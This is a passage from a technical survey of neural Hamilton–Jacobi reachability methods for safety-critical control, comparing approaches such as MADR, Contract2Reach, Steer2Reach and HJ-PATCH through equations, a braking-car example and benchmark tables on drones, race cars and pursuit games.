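With a disturbance, the value of an arbitrary rollout is neither an upper nor a lower bound on V. On the road with an unknown slope (d between −1 and 1 m/s²), the true value from 12 m at 10 m/s is −0.5. A rollout with full braking on level ground gives 2, which falsely labels the state safe. A rollout with braking of 4 m/s² and the worst slope gives −4.7. To get reliable labels, the planner would have to optimise two opposing input sequences at once, which is much harder than maximising a single number.

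*MADR* (MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach; Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) takes the opponent's moves from the network. At each simulated step, the disturbance is the one that lowers the current V_θ fastest according to its gradient. The planner searches for the best control sequence against this opponent and records the highest result as the label. For a second set of labels, the control follows the gradient, the planner searches for the most damaging disturbance, and the lowest result becomes the label. If both searches were perfect and every rollout covered the full horizon, the first set would bound V from above and the second from below, and the two bounds would meet once the gradients were right. Real searches are imperfect, so the labels only approximate these bounds.

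The opponent is only as good as V_θ, so MADR has no pretraining phase and creates its first labels after the curriculum has run for a while. It then renews them periodically, as DeepReach-MPC does. MADR always takes the gradient at the longest time to go that the curriculum has reached, because the network has not yet trained on longer ones. It also keeps the extra penalty for values that label a state safe when its rollout failed. *ConDR*, which uses MADR as a baseline, points out that the equation term still penalises errors in both directions equally.

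Teoh and colleagues tested MADR on the quadrotor with wind that exerts forces and torques. MADR had a safe rate of 98.9% across 100,000 simulated trajectories, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a controller and an adversary against each other. MADR took 4.2 hours to train, while plain DeepReach took 1.7.

Teoh and colleagues compared MADR, DeepReach and ISAACS with a grid solution in a pursuit game between two vehicles with three variables each. The true unsafe set filled 7.5% of the region they examined. MADR labelled 7.8% of the region unsafe, DeepReach 4.6% and ISAACS 0.4%. DeepReach must therefore have missed at least 39% of the unsafe states, and ISAACS at least 95%. The reported overlaps with the true solution differ much less, at 0.997 for MADR, 0.969 for DeepReach and 0.928 for ISAACS. Given these volumes, they can only be overlaps of the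 safe sets, which fill more than nine tenths of the region. For the unsafe sets, the overlap cannot exceed 0.96 for MADR, 0.61 for DeepReach and 0.05 for ISAACS.

The policies also played each other from 100 states that are barely safe for the evader. The grid solution's pursuer caught MADR's evader 17 times, the ISAACS evader 60 times and DeepReach's 71 times. It also caught the grid solution's own evader 10 times, although an evader playing optimally would never be caught from these states.

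In a game between two drones with ten variables each, no grid solution exists. Depending on the pursuer, MADR's evader lost 0 to 7% of the games, DeepReach's 8 to 11%, and an evader that planned online 21 to 29%. MADR's pursuer had no clear advantage. It caught DeepReach's evader in 10% of the games, while DeepReach's own pursuer caught it in 8%. Teoh and colleagues leave convergence, error bounds and formal guarantees to future work.

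### Labels from a linearised game

Linear supervision, the method for which Sharpless and colleagues designed the publisher–subscriber system, gets its labels from an easier game. It replaces the dynamics with their linear approximation around an operating point, such as a hovering drone, and keeps the disturbance. For linear dynamics, the Hopf formula gives the value at a single state without a grid. If the controller wants to reach a target, and so makes l as small as it can, the value at a fixed final time s is

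V_s(x) = max over p of { p · Φ(s)x − l*(p) + ∫₀ˢ H_lin(p, σ) dσ }.

The matrix Φ(s) advances a state by s seconds when all inputs are zero. The function l*(p) is the maximum over y of p · y − l(y). H_lin(p, σ) is the minimum over u and maximum over d of p · Φ(σ)(Bu + Cd), where B and C are the input matrices of the linear dynamics. H_lin measures the effect of inputs σ seconds before the end. The label is the smallest V_s for s between 0 and τ.

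The vector p has one entry per state variable, so a label for a 50-variable system requires optimising over 50 numbers for each s. This optimisation is convex, and therefore reliable, if l is convex and H_lin has the right curvature. H_lin has this curvature, for example, when control and disturbance act through the same inputs and the control is stronger.

Sharpless and colleagues use the labels in two ways. In the first, the loss initially measures error against the linear values and their slopes, then gradually shifts weight to the equation error. The network starts from a roughly correct function, so it needs no time curriculum. In the second, the network takes an extra input that blends the linear dynamics (at 0) into the true ones (at 1). The labels apply only at 0, where they are correct, so they never conflict with the equation, which applies everywhere.

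In four versions of a 50-variable publisher–subscriber game, both ways were more accurate than the equation alone, and the first was nearly 20 times faster. They also tried a ten-variable drone that has to avoid a pillar:

| Method | Recovered volume | False-safe states | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 81.1% | 1.86% | 2.5 h |
| Linear labels, then equation | 94.9% | 0.73% | 0.5 h |
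| Blended dynamics | 88.9% | 0.91% | 4.5 h |

The linear values for the drone came from a network trained on the linear equation, without the Hopf formula. Sharpless and colleagues suspect that noise in these values hurt the blended version's performance, and that the simpler version did well because the true solution is not very nonlinear. They revised their abstract to describe improvements in "either speed or accuracy" instead of "speed and accuracy", which better fits the slower blended version.

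The labels are unreliable where the linear model is inaccurate. Sharpless and colleagues prove a local bound on the gap between the linear and the true value. It compares two linear games in which an extra player can push the system by as much as the two models differ, helping the controller in one game and hindering it in the other. The bound shrinks to zero near the operating point but can be large elsewhere. The drone's sideways acceleration is g tan θ at a tilt of θ, which the linear model approximates as gθ. This is 8% too low at 0.5 radians and more than half too low at 1.2 radians. A drone that tilts steeply towards the pillar may then get a label that is too high, an error that a complete rollout of the true dynamics would avoid. In the best drone runs with fixed settings, the weight on the equation rose only to 0.6, so the linear labels still influenced the network at the end. Teoh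 and colleagues note that the method works poorly with angles, which most robots have among their state variables.

### What the labels cost

All three methods add settings to a training procedure that already had many. DeepReach-MPC users must choose the number of starting states, the size of the random variations, the refinement interval, the length of each phase and the false-safe penalty. Some of these choices have little effect on one system and a large effect on another. Leaving out pretraining or fine-tuning changed the quadrotor's recovered volume by at most half a percentage point, but lowered the race car's by about ten points. The race car's recovered volume was zero with 150,000 starting states, 53% with 210,000 and 76% with 300,000.

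Park and Tu consider such pipelines hard to implement and tune. They reran DeepReach-MPC on a single H200 GPU and compared it with two methods that use no labels. One is plain equation training, and the other is their own version, which takes its training points from simulated trajectories. The table shows the overlap between the set of states each network labelled safe and the set its controller kept safe. For the publisher–subscriber system, the sets are instead those from which it reaches the target.

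| System | Plain equation | Points from trajectories | DeepReach-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race car | 0.70 (47 min) | 0.74 (106 min) | 0.96 (306 min) |
| Quadrotor | 0.91 (48 min) | 0.95 (87 min) | 0.99 (118 min) |
| Publisher–subscriber | 0.00 (18 min) | 0.99 (51 min) | 0.98 (83 min) |

The labels helped most on the race car, whose dynamics are so sensitive at high speed that simulated trajectories often drift far from the true ones. This drift harms Park and Tu's own method by moving its training points to the wrong places. They think it harms the labels less, since a bad rollout only makes some training targets inaccurate.

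The planner's mistakes also carry over into the labels, though the equation can correct some of them. At speeds above 6 m/s, the race car's learned policy kept 76.9% of starting states safe, compared with 69.4% for the planner. In the publisher–subscriber results, DeepReach-MPC found almost exactly the right set, but its values had a relative error of 0.57, compared with 0.10 for Park and Tu's method. Poor labels may be the cause, but the two methods also use different networks, so the comparison does not establish this.

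## Learning the value function without an equation residual

Training on the equation error requires differentiating the network twice, first with respect to its inputs, to get the slopes in the error, and then with respect to its weights. The second differentiation adds computation to each training step. Other methods avoid differentiating twice by comparing values at neighbouring states, or by learning the controller rather than the value function.

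### Earlier alternatives

Jiang, Chou and colleagues (2016), in *Using Neural Networks to Compute Approximate and Guaranteed Feasible Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDE Solutions*, trained a network to output controls for steering a constant-speed car from a given start to a given target in the least time. The network returns a short sequence of turns with durations, and a simulator runs the sequence backwards from the target. The simulated path may miss the intended start, but the same controls lead from the state where it ends to the target, so their total duration is an upper bound on the least time from that state. The bound is guaranteed only if the model is exact and there are no disturbances, and it can be loose. From one start it was 26.5 s when the true minimum was 14.8 s, and from another it was 10.2 s when the true minimum was 10.0 s. The method took about five minutes on a laptop, while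 a grid solver took four days on a desktop, but the method covers only a corridor between one start and one target.

Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability*, learned a controller for the whole state space. They assumed that the inputs enter the dynamics linearly and that each input has its own fixed limits. The best value of each input is then always one of its two limits (bang-bang control), so one binary classifier per input is enough to represent the controller.

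One method trains classifiers backwards from the end of the horizon. At each time step, it draws up to 200,000 random states and tries each input at both limits. It simulates the rest of the horizon under the classifiers already trained and labels the state with the better limit. Small networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons learn these labels. The networks don't store V, so finding a state's value requires simulating the learned controller from that state. Without a disturbance, the result can never be better than the optimum, so the computed reach-avoid set lies inside the true one. With a disturbance, this holds only if the disturbance's worst-case policy is known in advance, because a learned disturbance may be too weak. For a four-variable vehicle, the method took 30 minutes, while a grid with 121 points per axis took three days. Each label requires a simulation to the end of the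 horizon, so the computation grows with the square of the number of time steps.

Darbon, Langlois and Meng (2019), in *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for some Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equations*, found networks that solve certain equations exactly. Their network computes

V(x, τ) = max over i of { pᵢ · x + τhᵢ − cᵢ },

where each neuron has a vector pᵢ and two numbers, hᵢ and cᵢ. This is the Hopf formula with a finite list of vectors instead of a search over all of them. Darbon and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on these numbers, the function is the viscosity solution of ∂V/∂τ = H(∇V) for a Hamiltonian with H(pᵢ) = hᵢ. The starting function must be convex, and H may depend only on the gradient and not on the state. The braking car already violates the second condition, since its H contains the speed v. The equation also lacks the condition V ≤ l, so it gives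 the value at a fixed final time and not a tube.

An exact network can be large or hard to train. One of their examples with n variables needs 2ⁿ neurons, though another needs only 2n + 5. When they fitted two-neuron networks to data with 32 variables, the average relative squared error in the vectors pᵢ was 0.40 in the worst of four cases.

### A contraction without discounting

The method in *Contract2Reach* keeps the general Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, for systems without a disturbance, but replaces its slopes with differences. The slope along time becomes

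∂V/∂τ ≈ [V(x, τ) − V(x, τ − Δt_time)] / Δt_time.

For the Hamiltonian, the method moves the system forward by a short time Δt_space and compares values at the same time to go:

H ≈ max over u of [V(x + f(x, u)Δt_space, τ) − V(x, τ)] / Δt_space.

Setting the two expressions equal, solving for V(x, τ) and adding the condition V ≤ l gives

V(x, τ) = min{ l(x), (1 − β_c) V(x, τ − Δt_time) + β_c · max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δt_space, τ) },

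with β_c = Δt_time / (Δt_space + Δt_time).

The values at time to go τ form one slice of the value function. Once the slice for τ − Δt_time is finished, the only unknown is the new slice, which appears on both sides of the equation. The method inserts a guess on the right and gets an improved guess on the left. If two guesses differ by at most D anywhere, their maxima over u also differ by at most D. The factor β_c reduces this bound to β_c·D, and taking the minimum with l cannot increase it. Because β_c is less than one, the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded guess.

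The experiments use Δt_time = 0.02 s and Δt_space = 0.005 s, so β_c = 0.8. For the car at 12 m and 10 m/s with one second to go, the true value is 4.5. The finished slice for 0.98 s gives 4.601 at this state. After 0.005 s of full braking the car is at 11.95 m and 9.975 m/s, where the one-second value is 4.475. The update returns

0.2 · 4.601 + 0.8 · 4.475 = 4.5002,

so the discretisation error is only 0.0002. If the guess for the new slice is 2 too high everywhere, the update returns 6.1002, which reduces the error to 1.6, and after ten updates it is about 0.2. But if the finished slice is also 2 too high, the update returns 6.5 again. The contraction removes errors from the guess and passes on errors from the slice before it.

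Reinforcement-learning methods usually get a contraction by discounting later values, which changes the function they learn. Here the contraction comes from the discretisation, and the convergence theorem applies to the original value function. If the set of controls is closed and bounded, and f and l are bounded and Lipschitz in the state, the exact fixed points converge to the viscosity solution as both steps go to zero. The limit does not depend on the ratio of the steps, but a smaller Δt_space moves β_c closer to one and slows the updates. The proof works by checking the Barles–Souganidis conditions for monotone schemes and gives no rate of convergence.

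The theorem does not cover the networks that approximate the slices. For those, *Contract2Reach* cites a standard bound from dynamic programming. If the network's error is at most e_V per update and imperfect controls add at most e_π, the value of the resulting policy is eventually within (e_π + 2β_c e_V)/(1 − β_c)² of the optimum. At β_c = 0.8, an e_V of 0.01 alone allows a deviation of 0.4 within a single slice. Applying the bound also requires the largest error over all states, which training on samples does not measure.

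### Training one slice at a time

Each slice has its own network. The first learns l, and each later one starts from the weights of its predecessor, trains for 30,000 steps and is then frozen. A one-second horizon takes 50 slices after the first, or 1.5 million training steps, compared with 110,000 in the original DeepReach. Each step is simpler, because the loss only compares the network's output with a target number. The method still uses the gradient of V to choose controls during rollouts, but it never differentiates through that gradient. The networks use tanh, which gave poor results when Bansal and Tomlin trained on the equation error.

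The training target for a state combines two estimates from the same rollout. The first applies the update over four successive space steps, so the prediction of the network being trained has a weight of 0.8⁴ = 0.41, and the rest comes from frozen slices and the values of l along the rollout. The second follows the rollout for up to 0.2 or 0.4 s, depending on the system, and takes the smaller of the lowest l along the way and the frozen value at the end. It does not use the network being trained. Like any rollout result, it is a lower bound on the true value if the frozen slice is accurate.

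For the quadrotor and the publisher–subscriber system, the target is the smaller of the two estimates, so an overoptimistic network cannot raise it above what the rollout supports. For the vertical drone, the target is the first estimate alone.

Sampling concentrates on the boundary, where V = 0. The method takes pairs of visited states with opposite signs of V and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds the sign change. For example, suppose one state has a car at 13 m and the other has it at 9 m, both at 10 m/s. If V is accurate, the first midpoint, at 11 m, is safe, and the next, at 10 m, is on the boundary. For the two larger systems, 42% of the starting states are boundary points, 28% come from earlier rollouts and 30% are sampled uniformly. The drone has few enough variables that it doesn't need boundary points.

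### Boundary errors that volumes miss

*Contract2Reach* compares the method with DeepReach-MPC and with Park and Tu's method, which trains on points from simulated trajectories. The table shows each method at its best learning rate. The overlap is the same measure as in Park and Tu's comparison, and the false-safe rate is the share of states labelled safe that failed.

| System | Method | Overlap | False-safe rate | Boundary error | Slices with wrong number of curves |
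|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | DeepReach-MPC | 0.974 | 1.41% | 0.061 | 1% |
| | Park and Tu | 0.953 | 2.58% | 0.080 | 2% |
| | Contract2Reach | 0.996 | 0.06% | 0.023 | 1% |
| Quadrotor | DeepReach-MPC | 0.998 | 0.14% | – | – |
| | Park and Tu | 0.950 | 0.20% | – | – |
| | Contract2Reach | 0.993 | 0.24% | – | – |
| Publisher–subscriber (40) | DeepReach-MPC | 0.983 | 0.25% | 0.424 | 72% |
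| | Park and Tu | 0.968 | 2.53% | 0.553 | 62% |
| | Contract2Reach | 0.963 | 3.04% | 0.350 | 27% |

The last two columns compare the learned boundary with a reference on 100 two-dimensional cross-sections of the state space. The boundary error on each cross-section is the 95th percentile of the distances between the learned and reference boundaries, and the table shows the average of the ten largest errors. The quadrotor has no reference solution.

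On the drone, Contract2Reach beats DeepReach-MPC on every measure except the number of curves, where they tie. The hardest cross-section has a motor too weak to hold the drone up, and only a thin region survives the 1.2 seconds. DeepReach-MPC missed this region at four of five learning rates, while Contract2Reach found it at all five. On the quadrotor, the two methods are about equal. Contract2Reach's overlap averaged over learning rates is listed as 0.995, higher than the 0.993 listed for its best rate. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so differences this small mean little.

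The results on the 40-variable system conflict. DeepReach-MPC has the higher overlap and a false-safe rate twelve times lower, but it predicts no boundary at all on some cross-sections. On one cross-section with four boundary curves, it found only two at every learning rate. These cross-sections fix many subscribers at one common value, and such states fill a negligible part of the 40-dimensional cube, so uniform test samples almost never land near them. Contract2Reach drew a boundary on every cross-section, but an error of 0.35 is large in a region only 2 units wide. It also wasn't less sensitive to the learning rate in every respect, since its average overlap fell to 0.922 while that of DeepReach-MPC stayed at 0.980. The lost overlap came mostly from labeling safe states unsafe, as its average false-safe rate was 1.5%, lower than at the best learning rate.

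### Choosing actions by comparing values

Zeyuan Feng, who also led the work on DeepReach-MPC, took a different route with Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. Their solver allows a disturbance and treats time as discrete from the start. If x⁺ is the state one time step later, the value function satisfies the Bellman–Isaacs equation

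V(x, τ) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x⁺, τ − Δt) }.

The right-hand side contains the value function only at a shorter horizon, so the solver doesn't need to find a fixed point within a slice. The difficulty is the maximum and minimum over the inputs. As in the work of Rubies-Royo and colleagues, the solver assumes that the inputs enter linearly and tries each input at its two limits while holding the others at a baseline. But it compares the learned values one step later instead of simulating to the end of the horizon.

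In one step of 0.1 s, the car at 12 m and 10 m/s moves to 11 m, where its speed is 10 m/s without braking and 9.5 m/s with full braking. The long-horizon values of these two states are 1.0 and 1.98. Full braking leads to the higher value, so it is the label. A policy network learns such labels for control and disturbance together, with less weight on labels from ambiguous comparisons. Ordinary supervised training replaces the contest between controller and adversary used in methods such as ISAACS.

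Half of the value network's targets use the labelled actions for one step, and the other half come from rollouts of up to five steps under the policy network. The horizon is divided into windows, each with its own value and policy networks. Before freezing a window, the solver simulates the learned policies to the window's end, takes the frozen value there and corrects the value network, with an extra penalty for false-safe states. The solver doesn't use the value function's slopes, so ordinary ReLU networks are enough. It also needs only a simulator that returns the next state, which is why it could train on images for a model race car. That hardware test is discussed later under safety filters.

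The table compares it with DeepReach-MPC and with reinforcement learning. Feng, Sahin and colleagues used ISAACS for reinforcement learning, except in the narrow passage, where they used a related reach-avoid method. The recovered volume is calculated with a permitted violation rate of at most 1%.

| Benchmark | Measure | DeepReach-MPC | Reinforcement learning | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
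| Narrow passage (10 variables), typical starts | Success rate | 2.5% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| Narrow passage, whole state space | Recovered volume | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Quadrotor and gate (13) | Success rate | 0.6% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Quadrotor and gate | Recovered volume | 0% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Publisher–subscriber (40) | Mean squared error | 0.007 | 1.717 | 0.006 |
| Publisher–subscriber (80) | Mean squared error | 0.026 | 5.886 | 0.023 |

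The narrow passage problem is an eight-second version of DeepReach's problem with two cars and a stranded vehicle. One car has to give way early, so short-sighted behaviour fails. In the gate problem, a quadrotor must fly through a one-metre opening while staying within speed limits. The low success rate there is partly unavoidable, because gravity pushes the quadrotor past the vertical speed limit from most random starting states. A carefully tuned online planner achieved 2.1%. The learned value function was also conservative, labelling as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which its own controller succeeded. On the publisher–subscriber systems, the advantage over DeepReach-MPC is too small to matter.

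Two games tested the disturbance. In a four-variable collision problem, the solver had 206 false-safe states in 20,000 rollouts, while a grid solver had 1,569 because of numerical artefacts. In a ten-variable chase, two learned pursuers caught an online-planning evader in 88% of trials, while online-planning pursuers caught it in 36%. The online-planning pursuers never caught the learned evader in 50 trials.

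### Errors from time steps and frozen networks

Discrete time introduces other errors. A method that checks l only at the steps can miss an obstacle thinner than the distance the system covers in one step. The method of Feng, Sahin and colleagues can check intermediate states, but this requires more simulation. A shorter step is not always better. With a step of 0.02 s, the two values in the braking example differ by only 0.2 instead of almost 1, so a modest network error can reverse the choice. In the narrow passage, the success rate was 82% with steps of 0.025 s, above 99.9% with 0.125 or 0.15 s, and 79% with 0.3 s. With 0.3 s steps, the value function labelled all the typical starts unsafe.

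Restricting the inputs to their limits also introduces error. In continuous time, rapid switching between full and no braking can imitate half braking, but with a finite time step it does so only approximately. Feng, Sahin and colleagues prove that, without a disturbance, the restriction can only make the exact discrete solution too cautious, and that this error vanishes as the step goes to zero. Their worst case resembles a vehicle on a narrow ridge, where any full steering command makes it fall. With a disturbance, the restriction also weakens the disturbance, so the solution can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

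Both solvers train partly on their own predictions, a practice called bootstrapping. *Contract2Reach* found that fitting all stored targets at every step made the network memorise outdated ones, so each step uses only a quarter or half of them. Freezing stops the targets from moving but makes mistakes permanent. If each of 50 slices added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the final value would be off by 0.5. In the narrow passage, skipping the correction before freezing reduced the success rate from 99.7% to 65.6%.

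Replacing the windows with a single network reduced it to 9.3%, the largest drop of any change tested. The single network did not use value gradients either, so avoiding them cannot by itself explain the solver's success on this problem. Contract2Reach differs from DeepReach-MPC in several ways, including separate networks for each slice and training points on the boundary, and its benchmarks do not test these changes separately.

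## Choosing training points and repairing errors locally

DeepReach draws its training states uniformly from the region of interest. This works well with three variables, but with ten or more it wastes most of the samples.

### How thinly uniform samples spread

Suppose every state variable runs from −1 to 1 and the boundary of the safe set is the flat surface x₁ = 0. A uniform sample has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of this surface, however many variables there are, so about 650 of the 65,000 samples in one DeepReach training step are near the boundary. With two variables, the boundary is a line, and 650 points can cover it spaced about 0.003 apart. With 13 variables, the boundary has 12 dimensions, and even a grid with two points per axis needs 4,096 points. A full run of 6.5 billion samples puts about 65 million near the boundary, which is enough for a grid with four points per axis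 but not five.

Samples near a given trajectory are rarer still. A box that spans a tenth of each variable's range fills 10⁻¹³ of a 13-dimensional space. If such a box surrounds each of the 50 states of a simulated trajectory, the chance that any of the 6.5 billion samples lands in one of them is at most about 3%.

Some uniform samples are not physical states. In the 13-variable quadrotor model, four numbers describe the orientation, and their squares must add up to one. If a program draws each number independently between −1 and 1 and does not rescale them, only about 2.5% of the draws give a vector whose length is within 1% of one.

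Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove a related limit for a different task, estimating the set of states a system can reach from a given starting set using only the end points of random trajectories. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows roughly as (R/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, R the size of the starting set and r the required accuracy. The result does not apply to training on the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, which also constrains the function between the samples.

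In *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations*, Gim, Yang and Kim (2026) measured how much a better choice of training points can help. Their quadrotor has ten variables and moves partly at random, and the value is the probability that it will be inside a target box at a fixed time. For each new training set, they draw 400,000 uniform candidates and pick 50,000, favouring those where the network currently returns about 0.5. A candidate where it returns 0.5 is about 35 times as likely to be picked as one where it returns 0.

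With the same network and nominal training budget, the relative error was 1.15% with these points and 99.6% with uniform ones. A network that returned zero everywhere would have an error of 100%, so the network trained on uniform points had learned almost nothing. On a three-variable version of Air3D, uniform sampling gave an error of about 3%. The ten-variable comparison is a single run, and the errors come from one two-dimensional slice of the state space.

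### Steering the samples with the current value function

Steer2Reach, the trajectory-sampling method of Park and Tu, begins each training step with 512 uniformly drawn states at the full time to go. From each one, the program simulates 50 steps to the end of the horizon. The control is the one that raises the current V_θ fastest according to its gradient, and the disturbance is the one that lowers it fastest. Each step also adds a little random noise:

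x_next = x + f(x, u_θ, d_θ)Δt + σ√Δt · ξ,

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. With σ = 0.01, the noise alone adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.01 per variable over one second.

This gives about 26,000 states, each paired with the time left when the trajectory reached it. The program shuffles them and computes the squared equation error at 4,096 of them. It treats the points as fixed data, so training changes the value function at these points but does not move them. The loss does not include the smallest l along the trajectory, which DeepReach-MPC would use as a label.

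The braking car suggests why this helps. From 12 m at 10 m/s with one second to go, full braking takes the car to 7.6 m at 7.5 m/s after half a second, and to 4.5 m at 5 m/s at the end. The true value is 4.5 at every point of this path, and at the last point it equals l, which is known. A trajectory under good control therefore connects the starting state to the state that determines its value. Park and Tu took the idea from solvers for backward stochastic differential equations, which also compute a value along simulated forward paths.

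The comparison also includes residual-based sampling, which draws candidate points uniformly and gives priority to those with a large equation error. The table shows the percentage of starting states from which each learned controller succeeds, averaged over three runs.

| System | Plain equation | Residual-based | Steer2Reach | DeepReach-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone (2 variables) | 50.9 | 52.9 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
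| Pursuit game (3) | 91.8 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| Race car (7) | 66.8 | 40.2 | 71.9 | 82.1 |
| Quadrotor (13) | 87.2 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| Publisher–subscriber (40) | 38.8 | 23.2 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

Steer2Reach matches DeepReach-MPC on three systems and does worse on the quadrotor and the race car. Its values are more accurate on every system with a reference solution. Its relative error was 0.050 on the drone and 0.027 in the pursuit game, compared with 0.102 and 0.036 for DeepReach-MPC, and the gap on the 40-variable system, reported earlier, was also large. Park and Tu also list a "precision" for each method, but the formula they print is for recall, so it is unclear whether the figure reflects false-safe or false-unsafe states.

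Plain equation training on the 40-variable system produced a controller that succeeded almost as often as the others, even though the predicted and actual sets did not overlap. The best inputs for this system depend only on the signs of the value function's slopes, which can be right even when the values are far off.

Residual-based sampling barely helped on the larger systems and made the results for the race car much worse. It selects only from uniformly drawn candidate points, and it misses regions where a wrong function still satisfies the equation.

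Steering seems to account for most of the gain. In a separate test without the built-in condition V ≤ l, it cut the relative error from 0.65 to 0.015 on the drone and from 4.5 to 0.15 on the 40-variable system. The full method's error on the drone was 0.007 in that test but 0.050 in the main comparison, so small differences between methods mean little. Park and Tu used σ = 0.01 and 50 steps for every system, but the best settings varied across systems, and shorter steps did not always reduce the error.

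### Following the edge of the safe set backwards

Steer2Reach concentrates on states that the system visits, whether or not they are near the boundary. Contract2Reach's bisection finds the current network's boundary, which may be in the wrong place. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* computes boundary states from the dynamics alone.

Pontryagin's maximum principle is a classical result in optimal control that gives conditions every optimal trajectory must satisfy. It attaches a vector q, called the costate, to each state along the trajectory. Where V is smooth, q points along its gradient. Without a disturbance, the conditions are

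ẋ = f(x, u), q̇ = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ q, and u maximises q · f(x, u).

A trajectory that only just stays safe touches the edge of the failure set without crossing it. Where it touches, l(x) = 0, q = ∇l(x) and q · f(x, u) = 0. The last condition means that the system is moving along the edge.

For the car, l = p, so q = (1, 0) at the wall, and the last condition becomes −v = 0. The only touching point is therefore a car at rest against the wall. At s seconds before that point, the second component of q is −s, so full braking maximises q · f, and the car is at distance as²/2 with speed as. With a = 5 m/s², this gives 2.5 m and 5 m/s one second earlier, and 10 m and 10 m/s two seconds earlier. These are exactly the states with p = v²/(2a), the boundary found in the first section, computed here without a grid or a network.

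In general, the program follows the same procedure of drawing random states, using gradient descent to find nearby touching points, and integrating the equations backwards from each one. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so some of the states it finds may lie off the boundary. The derivation also assumes a smooth edge and a control that changes smoothly at the moment of contact. The second assumption can fail for a system that can change its velocity instantly, because it may run straight at the edge and still stop there. For short horizons the method misses part of the boundary, because a car that reaches the wall just as time runs out is still moving.

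The test system is a race car with eight state variables on an oval track. The network learns a variant of V that lets the car approach the boundary gradually. The training set takes 40% of its states from inside the safe set and 60% from the backward trajectories, shifted sideways by up to 10 cm so that they fall on both sides of the boundary. The baseline replaces that 60% with uniformly drawn boundary samples. The table gives the overlap between the learned safe set and a reference set, averaged over four networks.

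| Hidden layers | Epochs | Pontryagin sampling | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The two-layer network did better after 30,000 epochs with Pontryagin samples than after 70,000 with uniform ones. It is harder to tell how much less data Pontryagin sampling needs. At 50,000 epochs, 45,000 Pontryagin samples gave overlaps of 0.72 and 0.73 for the two network sizes, while 60,000 uniform samples gave 0.51 and 0.57. But the three-layer network had scored 0.63 with only 45,000 uniform samples, so adding more did not help, and the comparison doesn't show how many would match the Pontryagin results.

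After 30,000 epochs, the method cut the failure rate from 66% to 30% with two layers, but only from 50% to 45% with three. With longer training, the gap narrowed and the rate fell to about 8%. The method also cut failures at longer horizons, from 35% to 16% at 4.5 seconds and from 47% to 36% at six seconds. Even the lower rates are far too high for use without further correction. The reference set is itself a DeepReach network, trained for 300,000 epochs on 110,000 samples, so the overlaps measure agreement with a better-trained network, not with the true safe set.

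### When the network misdirects its own training

Before DeepReach, *Adaptive Deep Learning for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2019) used the current network to guide the choice of training data for optimal control. Its method was more than twice as accurate as a sparse-grid method and used about a twentieth of the data.

A fixed set of training points can miss important states. *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (2022) calls this problem distribution mismatch, in which the states a learned controller reaches drift away from its training data over time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, observed it in nonlinear tests that included a pendulum and a planar quadrotor. The equation error at the sampled points did not reveal the problem, but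 adding training points along the learned controller's trajectories was an effective remedy.

When training points are sampled along trajectories that follow the learned value function, errors in that function can steer the samples away from the regions where it is wrong. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the network wrongly rates the left side as unsafe. The robot's trajectories then go right, few training points fall on the left, and the error remains. This error only makes the robot too cautious, but underestimating a disturbance is more dangerous. If the network underestimates what an opponent can do, the simulated opponent acts poorly, and the trajectories miss states that a better opponent would force the system into. The network may then continue to rate those states as safe when they are not.

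Steer2Reach has two defences, uniform starting states and noise. But the starting states are uniform only at the full time to go. At all shorter times, the network itself determines where the points fall. On the race car, where the simulations are unreliable, many trajectories also left the permitted range of states. Park and Tu tried three ways of dealing with this, but none restored the performance. Moving the out-of-range points back to the limits, either during or after the simulation, piled up points there. Discarding them left too many points from the early part of each trajectory.

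Gim and colleagues give every candidate some chance of selection, and for the first 50 rounds they select using the known target instead of the untrained network. Points from Pontryagin's principle do not depend on the network, and neither does the validity of a counterexample returned by an exact verifier.

### Repairing a finished value function

Better sampling reduces errors but does not remove them. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces HJ-PATCH, an algorithm that repairs a finished value function on a grid, updating only the cells that may need it. The algorithm looks for a set in which the system can stay forever. A controller can keep the system in such a set if, everywhere on the boundary, some control keeps V from falling, which means H ≥ 0. The starting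 set must already exclude the failure states.

Suppose a network has learned the car's value function as if the brakes could deliver 8 m/s² when they deliver only 5. At 10 m/s it puts the boundary at 6.25 m instead of 10 m. The slope of this function along speed is −1.25 there, so H = −10 + 1.25 · 5 = −3.75, and even full braking cannot keep the value from falling. HJ-PATCH finds and corrects such errors as follows:

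1. It marks as active every grid cell whose value is close to zero. If a verifier has already certified some cells, it leaves them out.
2. It adds a small time step times min{0, H} to the value of each active cell, so values can fall but never rise.
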